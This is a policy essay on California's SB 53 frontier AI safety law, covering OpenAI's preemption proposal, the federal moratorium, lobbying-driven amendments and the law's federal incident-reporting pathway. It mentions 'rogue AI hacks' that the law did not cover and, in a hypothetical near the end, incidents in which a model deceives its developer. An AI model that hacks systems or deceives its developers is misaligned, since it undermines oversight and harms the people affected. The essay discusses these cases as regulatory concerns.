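Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, doubted that OpenAI wanted harmonized rules and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills. He called its position "very disingenuous", Transformer reported, because the company had never set out "coherent principles for US federal AI regulation". OpenAI's March proposal offered voluntary access to models in return for relief from state law, but it did not describe what a federal safety law should require. The company changed its position in 2026, when it backed matching state laws as the basis of a national standard.

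The best reply to Brundage is that OpenAI's motives don't determine whether California needed its own rules. A binding law with fines backs the voluntary Code, and the AI Office receives detailed evidence that SB 53 doesn't require developers to send to California. A state without a specialist AI regulator might reasonably prefer to rely on one with more information and more technical staff.

That reply has some force for oversight that regulators conduct in private, although the Code's drafters thought the AI Office was badly understaffed and wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. But such oversight does not replace what SB 53 gives the public and employees. The reply also does not support the other half of the proposal, accepting a CAISI agreement, because no binding safety law backed one. Lehane asked California to accept either substitute, so a developer could have chosen the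 weaker one.

### Three designs for recognition

*The Safe Harbor Trap* usefully distinguishes harmonization from substitution. Under harmonization, governments can align their definitions and cut duplicate paperwork while each keeps the power to enforce its own law. OpenAI's proposal would have taken that power from California wherever a substitute applied. A state that wants to avoid duplication has at least three options, which differ in what a developer must show and who checks it.

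**Signing counts as compliance.** Lehane proposed this design in his letter. It is easy to administer and gives companies certainty, because anyone can check whether a company has signed. But a developer that signs and then ignores its commitments has the same protection as one that keeps them, unless the state adds a way to revoke that protection.

**Meeting an equivalent rule counts.** The developer has to show that what it does satisfies the requirement. The EU takes roughly this approach with companies that decline to sign the Code. They can comply with the AI Act by other adequate means, but the European Commission expects them to explain how, for instance through a "gap analysis" comparing their measures with those in the Code. If California had adopted this design, a developer could have reused much of its European paperwork. It would still have had to publish its framework and protect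 its whistleblowers, because a gap analysis would have shown that the Code did not cover those duties. The drawback is that a company might believe two rules are equivalent and learn from the Attorney General, after an incident, that they are not.

**An equivalent rule counts only after a state agency approves it.** SB 53 uses this design only for incident reporting, where a developer can follow a federal rule instead of the state's once OES has designated it. Because the state compares the rules first, the developer knows in advance whether following the federal one is enough. But a company may have to file two similar reports until the agency acts, and the agency needs enough expertise to judge whether a federal rule is as strong as the state's.

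Newsom accepted part of OpenAI's concern. In his *SB 53 Signing Message*, he wrote that if the federal government adopted standards at least as protective as California's, the state would need to act so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had not endorsed the bill, said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". OpenAI had asked for much more. Under the law Newsom signed, a developer must publish its framework even if it has signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with CAISI.

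## The case for California legislating first

Most people who wanted California to act in 2025 agreed that a good federal law would be better. They thought the state should legislate anyway because Congress was unlikely to act soon, a state law would protect people in the meantime, Congress could later use it as a model, and companies might apply California's rules nationwide. The longer Congress waits, the more valuable the interim protection becomes, but the state law is of little use as a model if Congress never legislates.

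### Congress's record on technology

Wiener's low expectations of Congress came from experience. In 2018 California passed a data privacy law and Wiener's net neutrality law, which makes internet providers treat all websites alike. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview published three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, he pointed out that Congress had still not passed a law on either subject seven years later. He added that Congress had passed almost no significant technology regulation since the 1990s, even when Democrats controlled it.

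In *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* (Zeff, 2025), Wiener said that large technology companies had stopped federal regulation and that Trump was "rewarding his funders" by trying to block state AI laws. Teri Olle, whose organization Economic Security California Action co-sponsored SB 53, urged California to legislate "while our national leaders dither" in a July statement published by Encode AI (2025), another co-sponsor.

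Lobbying doesn't explain all of the delay. In 2024 eight House members from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, arguing that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected existing harms such as misinformation, according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism". If even some of California's own representatives doubted that catastrophic risk was the right subject, Congress was likely to be slow on frontier safety regardless of lobbying.

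His forecast held for at least the next year. In November 2026, just after winning Nancy Pelosi's former House seat, Wiener said he had hoped Congress would act decisively on AI by the end of the year, but that this did not appear to be happening (Newsroom America, *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push*, 2026).

Wiener objected even more strongly to Congress doing nothing itself while forbidding the states to act. Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports that he called this "absurd" in a February 2026 speech. He also told The New Republic that it was "a legal question" whether Congress could ban state rules without replacing them. That doubt looks weak, because Congress did much the same to state rules on airline fares in 1978. His objection was much stronger as an argument about what Congress ought to do, and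 many opponents of the moratorium had made that argument in 2025.

### Protection in the meantime

Before SB 53, developers chose what to tell the public about their models' dangers. Many published safety reports, but Zeff noted that they did so voluntarily and not always consistently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complained that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*).

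On 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature's final vote, Anthropic became the first large AI company to back SB 53, KQED reported. The company said it would rather have federal rules than a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington" (Anthropic, 2025).

Anthropic's main argument was about competition. As models grow more powerful, a developer that spends time on safety tests and publishes the results may lose ground to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to cut back. If the law requires all of them to disclose, none can gain an advantage by withholding results. Anthropic said the bill would formalize practices that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already followed. By that account, SB 53 would change little at first but would matter later, when a company might otherwise have stopped publishing. Anthropic also had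 a commercial interest in the bill, since a law close to its own practice would require little change from it and would bind its rivals.

The company warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, wanted the bill to require more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and said regulators should be able to update the rules. But legislators had just removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the bill covered, and instead told the state's Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year from 2027, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

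How much SB 53 protects people depends heavily on who reads the documents. According to Route Fifty, critics said the law let companies grade their own homework, and Wiener replied that the public and outside experts would do the grading. On the podcast, he said a company with no safety policy could say so, though he expected embarrassment to deter most. The statute appears stricter than that, because it requires large developers to write, implement and follow a framework.

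SB 53's interim protection is weakest for incidents. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) warned that the final law set a much higher bar for reporting than earlier drafts, which would lighten the burden on companies but could leave governments with less information. That concern proved justified within a year, when SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) described the hack as one of the first such incidents, and Wiener said the lack of coverage was a mistake. SB 53 gave the public more information and some employees more rights, but it is a poor early warning system because it does not cover an incident of this kind.

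### Newsom's signing message

Newsom wrote in the closing lines of *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) that California was protecting its own people now and also "pressing the federal government to act on national standards." The state can protect its residents without Congress, but national standards require federal action, and Newsom did not explain how a state law would bring that about.

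The rest of the message suggests that he was relying mainly on California's example. He wrote that the state could offer "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders", especially while there were no national AI safety standards. His office was blunter about why the country needed a blueprint, citing "the failure of the federal government" to enact sensible AI policy, and called SB 53 a model for the nation (Office of the Governor, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

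Newsom also allowed for a federal role. In his 2024 veto message, he rejected the idea that California had no role in the national security aspects of AI. In 2025, he wrote that overseeing these "involves joint work with the federal government", and he praised SB 53's federal compliance pathway for incident reports.

Newsom then asked the Legislature to align state law with any federal standards that appeared, "all while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53." The Legislature could easily do both if the federal standard were as strong as California's, but not if a weaker one prohibited stricter state rules. Newsom did not mention that possibility, although the moratorium's supporters had spent much of the year trying to override state law without setting any federal standard. "High bar" also overstates the law's strictness, because SB 53 lets each developer decide how much risk is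 acceptable.

None of this is binding. Micheli (2025) explained in *2025 Session Governor Bill Signing Messages* that California's constitution mentions only veto messages, and that governors use signing messages to express their wishes. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so another governor and a later Legislature will probably decide what alignment means.

### SB 53 as a model for Congress

Wiener said in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a "good national standard", but he did not want it to be the only one. He argued that AI was changing too quickly for lawmakers to pass one law and consider the job done. He seems to have had in mind a federal minimum that states could exceed. According to Newsroom America, he said after his election to Congress that he opposed broad preemption because states serve as laboratories.

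He also wanted Congress to go further than California by adding two safeguards that SB 53 lacks. His campaign platform called for third parties to check that developers met minimum safety standards, and for courts to have the power to halt a model's development if a company chose to pay its fines and carry on (Mission Local, 2026).

Anthropic also supported SB 53, but it hoped for uniform federal rules. On the day Newsom signed the bill, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised California's framework but said that federal standards "remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", The Hill reported. If Congress copied SB 53 word for word and barred states from adding to it, that would avoid the patchwork that worried Clark but prevent the state experiments that Wiener wanted to protect. Supporters could agree on SB 53 in 2025 without settling whether Congress should restrict the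 states in this way, because a state law cannot preempt the laws of other states.

A model law is more persuasive if it has worked somewhere. SB 53 should eventually produce some evidence, since OES and the Attorney General must publish anonymized summaries of incident and whistleblower reports every year from January 2027. But the law was untested when Newsom called it a blueprint. In February 2026, a month after it took effect, Wiener said it was too early to judge its success, although Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their frameworks.

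### Rules that reach beyond California

California can influence what happens in other states without action by Congress. Its government says that 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies are based there. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote that only California and the federal government had so much capacity to bind frontier developers. (Singer was a lead writer of the expert report that SB 53 drew on.) When a developer publishes a safety framework for California, people everywhere can read it, and it would be odd for the developer to test a model carefully for Californians but release the same model untested in other states. Experts told The Hill that California's rules could become a de facto national standard in this way.

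Enforcement does not spread so easily. People elsewhere benefit from the published documents but have to rely on California's officials to act on them.

Wiener's podcast interviewers, two law professors, were uneasy about this reach. Alan Rozenshtein thought states should be free to regulate data centers, or the use of AI in hiring and renting, but he saw the way a company builds its next frontier model as affecting people in Minnesota as much as people in California. "But isn't that kind of why we have Congress?" he asked. Kevin Frazier wondered how Wiener could welcome a law with national effects while objecting when other states tried to apply their abortion laws outside their borders.

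Wiener replied that companies doing business in California must follow its rules for protecting residents, and that this was very different from imprisoning someone in another state for helping with an abortion. He added that Congress could take over the subject but hadn't. This is a reasonable defense of SB 53, but it sets no clear limit, because Texas could use the same reasoning to impose its own rules on the same models. The problem is small when states only require publication, since a company can publish one document for California and a different one for Texas. It would be much larger if California forbade the release of a dangerous model, as SB 1047 would have done, because a company might withhold the model from the whole country. The argument from national reach therefore suits a disclosure law better than the stricter laws some of its supporters wanted.

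### From state law to federal law

Some supporters hoped that California's law would lead to a federal one. The United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney, wrote that if more states follow California, companies could face overlapping rules, increasing pressure on the federal government to pass an AI safety law that reduces the overlap. This would vindicate California's decision only if the federal law were at least as strong as SB 53.

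The most plausible step in the argument was that other states would copy California. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that states often wait for another to set a precedent. By October 2025, New York's legislature had passed a similar bill and a Republican in Michigan had introduced one. It was also plausible that companies would ask for a single rule, since many had been doing so all year.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that this demand would lead to a strong federal law. A company that dislikes the patchwork wants uniformity, which a weak federal ceiling would provide as well as a strong one. So would a ban on state rules with no federal rules to replace them. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted Washington to lead and was encouraged by talks in Congress about a federal standard. But he also objected that SB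 53 was "regulating how the technology is developed", according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025). A federal version of SB 53 would do the same, so he presumably wanted a different kind of federal standard.

Wiener told Frazier and Rozenshtein that he did not want a "watered-down ineffective law" that also preempted the states. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, gave the same warning in the title of *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*.

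The link could be stronger if enough senators refuse to preempt state law without federal protections, as they did in July 2025, because companies would then have to accept some substantive requirements in exchange for uniform rules. It could also be stronger because companies that already comply with SB 53 would lose little if Congress adopted the same duties. Anthropic was in that position, as were the other developers whose existing practices it cited.

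If other states pass SB 53 almost word for word, a developer can satisfy every one of these laws with much the same documents and has less reason to ask Congress to step in. If their laws differ, Congress comes under more pressure to act, but overriding the state laws without a replacement also becomes more appealing.

### The precedent of data privacy

California's 2018 privacy law is a useful test because it went through most of these steps. Other states followed, including Texas and Tennessee. Companies and many members of Congress wanted a single national law.

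California's early privacy legislation had helped create demand for a federal law, and Congress came close to passing one in 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker, objected that it did not guarantee Californians the protections they already had, and the House never voted on it.

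Wiener cited this history to show that Congress would not act. It supports that claim, and also his case for interim protection, because Californians kept their privacy rights throughout. But it is evidence against the hope that a state law will lead to a federal one, because copying by other states and demand from industry were not enough without agreement on whether the federal law would be a floor or a ceiling.

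SB 53 may be easier to turn into federal law than privacy legislation, which affects businesses across the economy. It applies to only a handful of developers, and its duties are modest enough that Congress could match them at little cost to companies that already comply. That advantage would shrink if California adopted the kill switches and mandatory verification that Newsom asked state agencies to study in September 2026. Congress would then have to match a stricter law or ask California to give up part of it, and the privacy bill failed over that choice.

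## Whether the moratorium fight changed the bill's timing and scope

On 9 July 2025, eight days after the Senate removed the moratorium, Wiener announced the duties that made SB 53 a frontier safety law. The timing suggests that the federal threat had been holding the bill back, although its supporters said California should not wait for Congress. Legislators cut several of the bill's requirements in late August and early September, while the White House and its allies in Congress were still looking for ways to restrain state AI laws.

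Most of the evidence suggests that the bill's timing and scope had other causes. Wiener appears to have been waiting for a report by experts Newsom had convened, and the later cuts to the bill followed industry objections. The moratorium may have delayed the announcement by up to three weeks, and its defeat gave the bill's sponsors a good argument for acting quickly.

### The two calendars

The votes in Sacramento, as the state senate's floor analysis and LegiScan record them, overlapped with the moratorium's progress through Congress.

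| 2025 | Washington | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March | | Newsom's experts publish a draft report |
| Mid-May | A House committee approves the moratorium | |
| 22 May | The House passes it | |
| 28 May | | The state senate passes SB 53, 37 to 0 |
| 17 June | | Newsom's experts publish their final report |
| 1 July | The Senate removes the moratorium, 99 to 1 | |
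| 8–9 July | | Wiener adds publication and reporting duties and announces them |
| 16 July | | An Assembly committee adds audits and a revenue threshold |
| 23 July | The White House releases its AI Action Plan | |
| 29 August–5 September | | Legislators narrow the bill |
| 13 September | | The state senate gives final approval, 29 to 8 |
| 18 September | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on state AI laws | |
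| 29 September | | Newsom signs SB 53 |

The House vote did not slow SB 53. The state senate's appropriations committee approved the bill 6 to 0 on 23 May, the day after the House passed the moratorium, and the full senate passed it five days later. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) reports that the moratorium had alarmed California officials. On 20 May, more than 30 state legislators from both parties wrote to House leaders to oppose it, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025).

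But at that stage SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, the provisions most likely to survive a moratorium. The May votes therefore don't show whether Wiener was holding back the publication requirements, which the moratorium would almost certainly have blocked.

### The July expansion

Wiener had an obvious reason to hold back the bill's duties, because California might not be able to enforce them. A week after the Senate removed the moratorium, he had bill text.

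Wiener's allies drew attention to the timing. Encode AI wrote in its 9 July release that the announcement came, "significantly", after "the demise of the AI moratorium". In the same release, Teri Olle said California should act "on the heels of the defeat" of the proposal. The American Bazaar, in an article that drew on Wiener's press release, also noted that the bill came just after the 99 to 1 vote.

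All of this presents the vote as a reason to pass the bill, without any claim that Wiener had delayed the text until the Senate acted. A politician can describe a bill as building on a favorable vote without having waited for that vote.

Wiener's office said the expert report had heavily influenced the amendments, according to *California lawmaker behind SB 1047 reignites push for mandated AI safety reports* (Zeff, 2025). Wiener's statement in the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also attributes the amendments to the report and does not mention the moratorium. The long release that the Office of Senator Scott Wiener issued in September traces the bill back to the SB 1047 veto and the report, and it does not mention the moratorium either.

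This silence about Congress is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wiener had good reason to present SB 53 as the experts' idea, whatever had determined its timing. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill and then chosen the experts himself.

### The expert report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led Newsom's working group. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on 17 June, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report endorsed no particular bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers disclose how they manage risk and outsiders can check those disclosures.

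The July amendments followed it closely. The bill's sponsors told legislators that the report "forms the foundation for SB 53" and matched four of its recommendations to the text:

- Developers should be open about risks and safeguards, so SB 53 made them publish a safety protocol.
- They should disclose what they found when they tested models before release, so the bill required a transparency report.
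- States should combine mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and the bill provided for both.
- Whistleblower protection should extend to dangerous conduct that breaks no law, as it did in the bill.

This match explains the content of the amendments but not their date, because Wiener could have written the same text and held it until the Senate voted. The better evidence on timing comes from statements made in March, which could not have been reactions to the moratorium because the House did not take it up until two months later. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, described SB 53 that month as a "placeholder" that it expected Wiener to fill with safety provisions from the experts' work (MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance*). CalMatters (2025) reported that Wiener said the draft report might influence SB 53.

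The moratorium also can't explain why Wiener didn't add publication duties in March and April, when he had the draft report's recommendations and faced no House moratorium. Waiting for the final version made sense, because the experts were still revising the draft after public comments and their finished report would carry more weight with Newsom. The final report also stated that evidence of models contributing to weapons risks and loss of control had grown since March.

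Li's involvement probably helped too. She had lobbied against SB 1047, so critics of that bill could not easily dismiss a report she led. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) suggested that the final report "perhaps gave the green light" to the expansion.

The legislative calendar left Wiener little time after that. California's legislators were due to be in recess from 19 July to 17 August, according to the Transparency Coalition's *AI Legislative Update* (2025). The session was due to end on 12 September. If Wiener had added the new duties after the recess, legislators would have had less than four weeks to examine and pass them. The Assembly's privacy committee heard the expanded bill on 16 July, about a month after the final report, and the Senate vote fell in the middle of that month.

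The moratorium can therefore account for at most the three weeks between 17 June and 8 July, and Wiener's staff needed some of that time to write the amendments. Wiener called the July text "a working draft", and it left the size of the penalties blank, so it doesn't look like a finished bill he was holding until Congress voted.

The Senate vote probably didn't determine when Wiener wrote the publication duties, but it kept them worth pursuing. If Congress had enacted the moratorium, he might have dropped them or passed them as a gesture.

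### New York under the same threat

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June, while the moratorium was still pending in the Senate. According to the California committee's comparison, the act before later amendments required developers to write safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A first violation of its transparency rules could cost up to $10 million and a repeat violation up to $30 million.

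The moratorium would have made these duties as hard to enforce as the ones Wiener added in July. New York's legislators passed them anyway, so the federal threat alone was not enough to stop a state from acting. They had no report from their own governor's experts to wait for, which fits the view that California's report explains its later date.

The comparison with New York has limits. California's legislature had until September, but New York's normally finishes its regular session in June, so waiting for the U.S. Senate could have meant waiting until 2026. Passing the act in June also committed New York to little, because MultiState noted that the governor could take until the end of the year to decide on it. Wiener may simply have been more cautious than his New York counterparts.

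### Evidence that could settle the timing

Dated drafts would help separate the two explanations. California legislators usually send proposals to the state's Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers draft the bill language. If Wiener asked for the new provisions in the second half of June, he was acting on the report without knowing how the Senate would vote. If he had a complete text in June and held it, or asked for one only after the vote, the moratorium is the better explanation.

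Messages between Wiener's office and the bill's sponsors could also show why he chose July, particularly those from Encode, which worked on both SB 53 and the campaign against the moratorium. Encode says it led five open letters against the moratorium in a month and a half, on behalf of more than 150 organizations and 850 parents. Encode is a small nonprofit and may have had less time for SB 53 during those weeks. If so, the moratorium fight would have affected the bill's timing independently of Wiener's strategy, but there is no direct evidence of this.

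### How the bill shrank

The Assembly's privacy committee expanded SB 53 again on 16 July, before the bill was later narrowed. It added annual outside audits from 2030, a requirement that developers disclose the capabilities they treat as dangerous, tiered penalties and a $100 million revenue threshold. The committee acted despite renewed objections from the technology industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025).

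The cuts began at the end of August and were extensive enough that the privacy committee had to hear the bill again on 11 September. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said legislators had "substantially amended" the bill on the Assembly floor since July, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). For that hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 13 ways the bill had become narrower and said all of them were "to address opposition concerns".

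That is direct evidence that opponents of the bill influenced the cuts, but it doesn't show which opponent wanted which change, or whether legislators also had Congress or Newsom in mind. The three most prominent cuts have somewhat different histories.

The committee had based the audit requirement on the expert report, which argued that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their models, and on the RAISE Act, which the committee believed also required audits. Removing the requirement went against the report, as the committee acknowledged in September. The SB 1047 veto doesn't explain the removal well either, because Newsom's veto message didn't object to that bill's audit requirement.

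The practical objection to the audits was that few qualified auditors existed. Commenters on the draft report had raised this problem, and the committee had delayed the requirement until 2030 because of it. On 27 August, two days before legislators dropped the audits, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry and trying to persuade Newsom to sign. Lobbying is therefore the best-supported cause for dropping the audits, and fear of a second veto is a reasonable inference. The committee's account does not connect the change to preemption.

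Wiener's 8 July text had no revenue threshold. A week later, the committee added a $100 million threshold to protect start-ups, using a figure from a transparency proposal that Anthropic had published on 7 July. By 2 September the threshold had risen to $500 million.

Neither the expert report nor the veto supports this increase. The experts warned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave China's DeepSeek as an example. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for overlooking smaller models. The main opposition letter doesn't explain the new figure either. In the passages the committee reprinted, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued that the bill should cover risky models regardless of who built them. Another opponent may have asked for $500 million, or legislators may have settled on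 it as a compromise.

Concern about the burden on start-ups is enough to explain a higher threshold. The committee gave that burden as its reason for the original threshold, without referring to Congress. A higher threshold could also have been an attempt to weaken the case for preemption, because the moratorium's supporters had argued that state laws hurt small firms most.

The change narrowed the bill for some developers and expanded it for others. Companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million lost most of their obligations. Frontier developers with less than $100 million in revenue, which had no duties under the July amendments, gained a few because the September text gives every frontier developer some basic duties. Legislators also broadened the definition of catastrophic risk in one respect, by lowering its casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

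Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The higher figure was in line with other frontier AI bills. It equaled the RAISE Act's maximum for a first violation, and SB 1047 would have allowed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

Newsom's veto message does not explain the lighter penalties, because he had written that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". Industry groups wanted lighter penalties, and in September they still called $1 million "excessive" for a possible paperwork error. Legislators did not grant the 60 days these groups had requested to correct violations, and even dropped the 30 days that the July amendments had allowed for the least serious ones. Lobbying is again the explanation that fits best, although the committee does not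 say how legislators arrived at $1 million.

### Requests that became amendments

The smaller changes show the influence of industry more clearly. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies sent their objections on 12 July, four days after the new text appeared, and several later amendments correspond to them:

- They objected to defining contractors as employees in the whistleblower provisions and suggested covering both groups under a separate term. Legislators went further and removed contractors' protection altogether.
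- They objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine which developers the law covered and suggested legislative oversight instead, which the final bill provides.
- They wanted the ban on false statements to cover only intentional or reckless ones. The final version exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
- They said developers might not know all the facts within 15 days of an incident, and the bill now lets developers amend their reports.
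- They asked that developers be able to rely on the model cards they already publish. The final version accepts a model card that contains the required information.

The groups still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, but in September they thanked legislators for "improvements made to the bill over the last several weeks". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, likewise described the law as weakened after lobbying by the technology industry. The matches between the groups' requests and the amendments don't prove that the requests caused the changes, since Newsom's office may have wanted some of them too. But together with the committee's stated reason, the matches are much stronger evidence than anything linking the cuts to Congress.

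### Where federal pressure could still have mattered

The White House released the AI Action Plan, with its threat to states' federal funding, five weeks before the cuts to SB 53 began. Some legislators may have wanted a lighter bill to avoid federal attention. A private message or later interview in which one of them said so would be good evidence, but the committee's documents attribute the changes to opponents of the bill. Newsom was also a more immediate danger to the bill than federal preemption, since he could veto it within weeks and the U.S. Senate had just rejected preemption almost unanimously.

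SB 53's text was nearly or entirely final by the time pressure from Congress returned. The moratorium was "back in play" as Newsom considered the bill, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again* (2025). On 18 September, a House subcommittee held a hearing whose title contrasted "a nationwide strategy" with "Californication" (House Judiciary Committee, *AI at a Crossroads*, 2026). The legislature had passed SB 53 five days earlier, so the hearing could have affected only Newsom's decision, and he signed the bill.

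A few provisions in the September text concern the federal government directly, including the federal compliance pathway for incident reports and the exclusion of lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk. These provisions show that legislators considered how SB 53 would fit with federal law, but not that they weakened the bill for fear of preemption. The committee also listed the bar on city and county rules among the changes made for the bill's opponents, which suggests that the patchwork argument had some success in California after failing to save the moratorium in Congress.

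## What the law's clauses on federal and international standards do

Several clauses in SB 53 refer to federal or international rules, but only the federal compliance pathway lets a developer meet a state duty by following a standard that California didn't write, and it covers only incident reports. The other clauses require developers to describe how they use outside standards, require a state department to consider those standards, or exempt some federal activity. An exemption for conflicts with federal contracts could weaken SB 53 more than the pathway does, because it applies to the whole law and needs no state approval.

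### How the pathway works

The pathway is part of section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which deals with incident reporting. Under the text that the California Legislature enacted, and that Counsel Stack reproduces from the state code, it has four steps:

1. OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for incident reporting must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
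2. A developer that wants to use the federal standard declares this to OES.
3. To the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, it counts as complying with California's section on incident reporting. If it fails to meet that standard, it violates SB 53.
4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or OES revokes the designation. OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

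OES doesn't have to designate any federal standard, and a developer can't opt in on its own just because it believes a federal rule is equally strict. If a federal agency weakened a designated rule, OES would have to revoke the designation, and California's own reporting duties would return. But the law sets no deadline for revocation and doesn't tell OES how often to check, so developers could follow the weakened rule until OES acted.

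The law includes guidance documents, which normally aren't binding. If OES designated one and a developer opted in, California could enforce it against that developer as state law. CAISI, which can't compel companies to do anything, could therefore write reporting standards that would bind every developer that chose them.

The pathway replaces both of the state's reporting deadlines, including the 24-hour one for emergencies, so OES would need to check that a federal rule also dealt with emergencies. It does not replace the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that large developers send to OES, because a different section requires those. It also does not affect safety frameworks, transparency reports, the ban on false statements or whistleblower protections. The statute limits the pathway to the incident-reporting section, although the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly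 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it more broadly as a way to designate federal rules as compliant "with this bill".

This is far less than OpenAI requested in August, when it asked California to treat developers as compliant once they signed the EU Code of Practice or a federal testing agreement. OES can't designate the Code, because it isn't a federal document. A testing agreement isn't a law, regulation or guidance document, and the ones CAISI has announced contain no incident-reporting standard for OES to compare with California's. Even if there were a suitable federal standard, signing up to it wouldn't be enough, because a developer would have to meet it.

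The pathway also can't help a developer that has to report the same incident in two states, because OES has no power to accept a report made under another state's law, even if that law sets a much shorter deadline, as New York's does.

If Congress set a federal ceiling on incident reporting, the ceiling would displace California's duty even if OES considered the federal rule too weak. The pathway is therefore useful only when a federal standard leaves state law in force, as a federal floor or voluntary guidance would.

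### Whether OES has approved a federal rule

In August 2026, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directed developers to a state portal for incident reports and internal-use summaries, and listed no federal alternative. OES had probably not designated one by then, because it would have had good reason to tell developers there where they could report. However, the page isn't a register of state regulations, and it can't rule out a designation between August and early December.

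OES has had few federal standards to choose from. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) reported that Newsom referred to "the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework" when he signed SB 53. Congress has not passed a frontier safety law since. The disclosure standard that Trump told the FCC chairman to consider in December 2025 could become an option if it included incident reports, but if it validly preempted California's rule, developers would not need OES's permission to follow it.

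Staffing could be another obstacle. Someone at OES has to compare federal rules with California's and keep checking them. The cost estimates in the state senate's floor analysis included no figure for OES. They did include about $2 million a year for the state Justice Department, partly to review incident reports, although by then the bill sent those reports to OES.

Without a designation, a developer has no federal standard to opt into. The three cases below are therefore hypothetical.

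### A faster deadline for fewer kinds of incident

Suppose CAISI published guidance that asked developers to report incidents within 72 hours but covered only the three kinds of critical safety incident that involve actual harm, not the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer.

This guidance would be stricter than SB 53 on timing and weaker on coverage. The statute doesn't specify whether OES should compare the two sets of rules as a whole or requirement by requirement. A developer could argue for comparing them as a whole, since "substantially equivalent" allows some differences and faster reports of deaths might be more useful to officials than any reports of deception.

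OES should probably refuse to designate the guidance. A developer that followed the guidance would count as complying with the entire incident-reporting section, so it would no longer have to report deception to anyone. That would defeat one of the law's stated purposes, to inform public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". SB 53 also instructs courts to interpret it liberally to carry out its purposes, which would help anyone who challenged the designation.

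The statute has no provision for partial designations, so OES could not easily accept the guidance for some incidents and keep the state's rule for deception. The statute also seems to require each federal document to meet the conditions separately, so adding a second document that covered only deception wouldn't help. But if the guidance covered all four kinds of incident and defined "bodily injury" slightly more narrowly than California does, OES could reasonably call it substantially equivalent.

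If OES refused, a developer that followed the guidance would have to report some incidents twice. The extra work would be modest, because California's form asks for only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short, plain description
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model

A developer that had already reported to CAISI would have most of this information. The greater burden would fall on its lawyers, who would have to apply two definitions to the same event.

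### A developer that opts in and misses the deadline

Suppose OES designated a federal regulation with a five-day deadline, and a developer that had opted in reported an incident to the federal agency nine days after discovering it. California's own rule would have allowed six more days. But the developer accepted the shorter deadline when it opted in, so missing it violated SB 53. Sending OES a copy of the report on the ninth day would not undo the violation.

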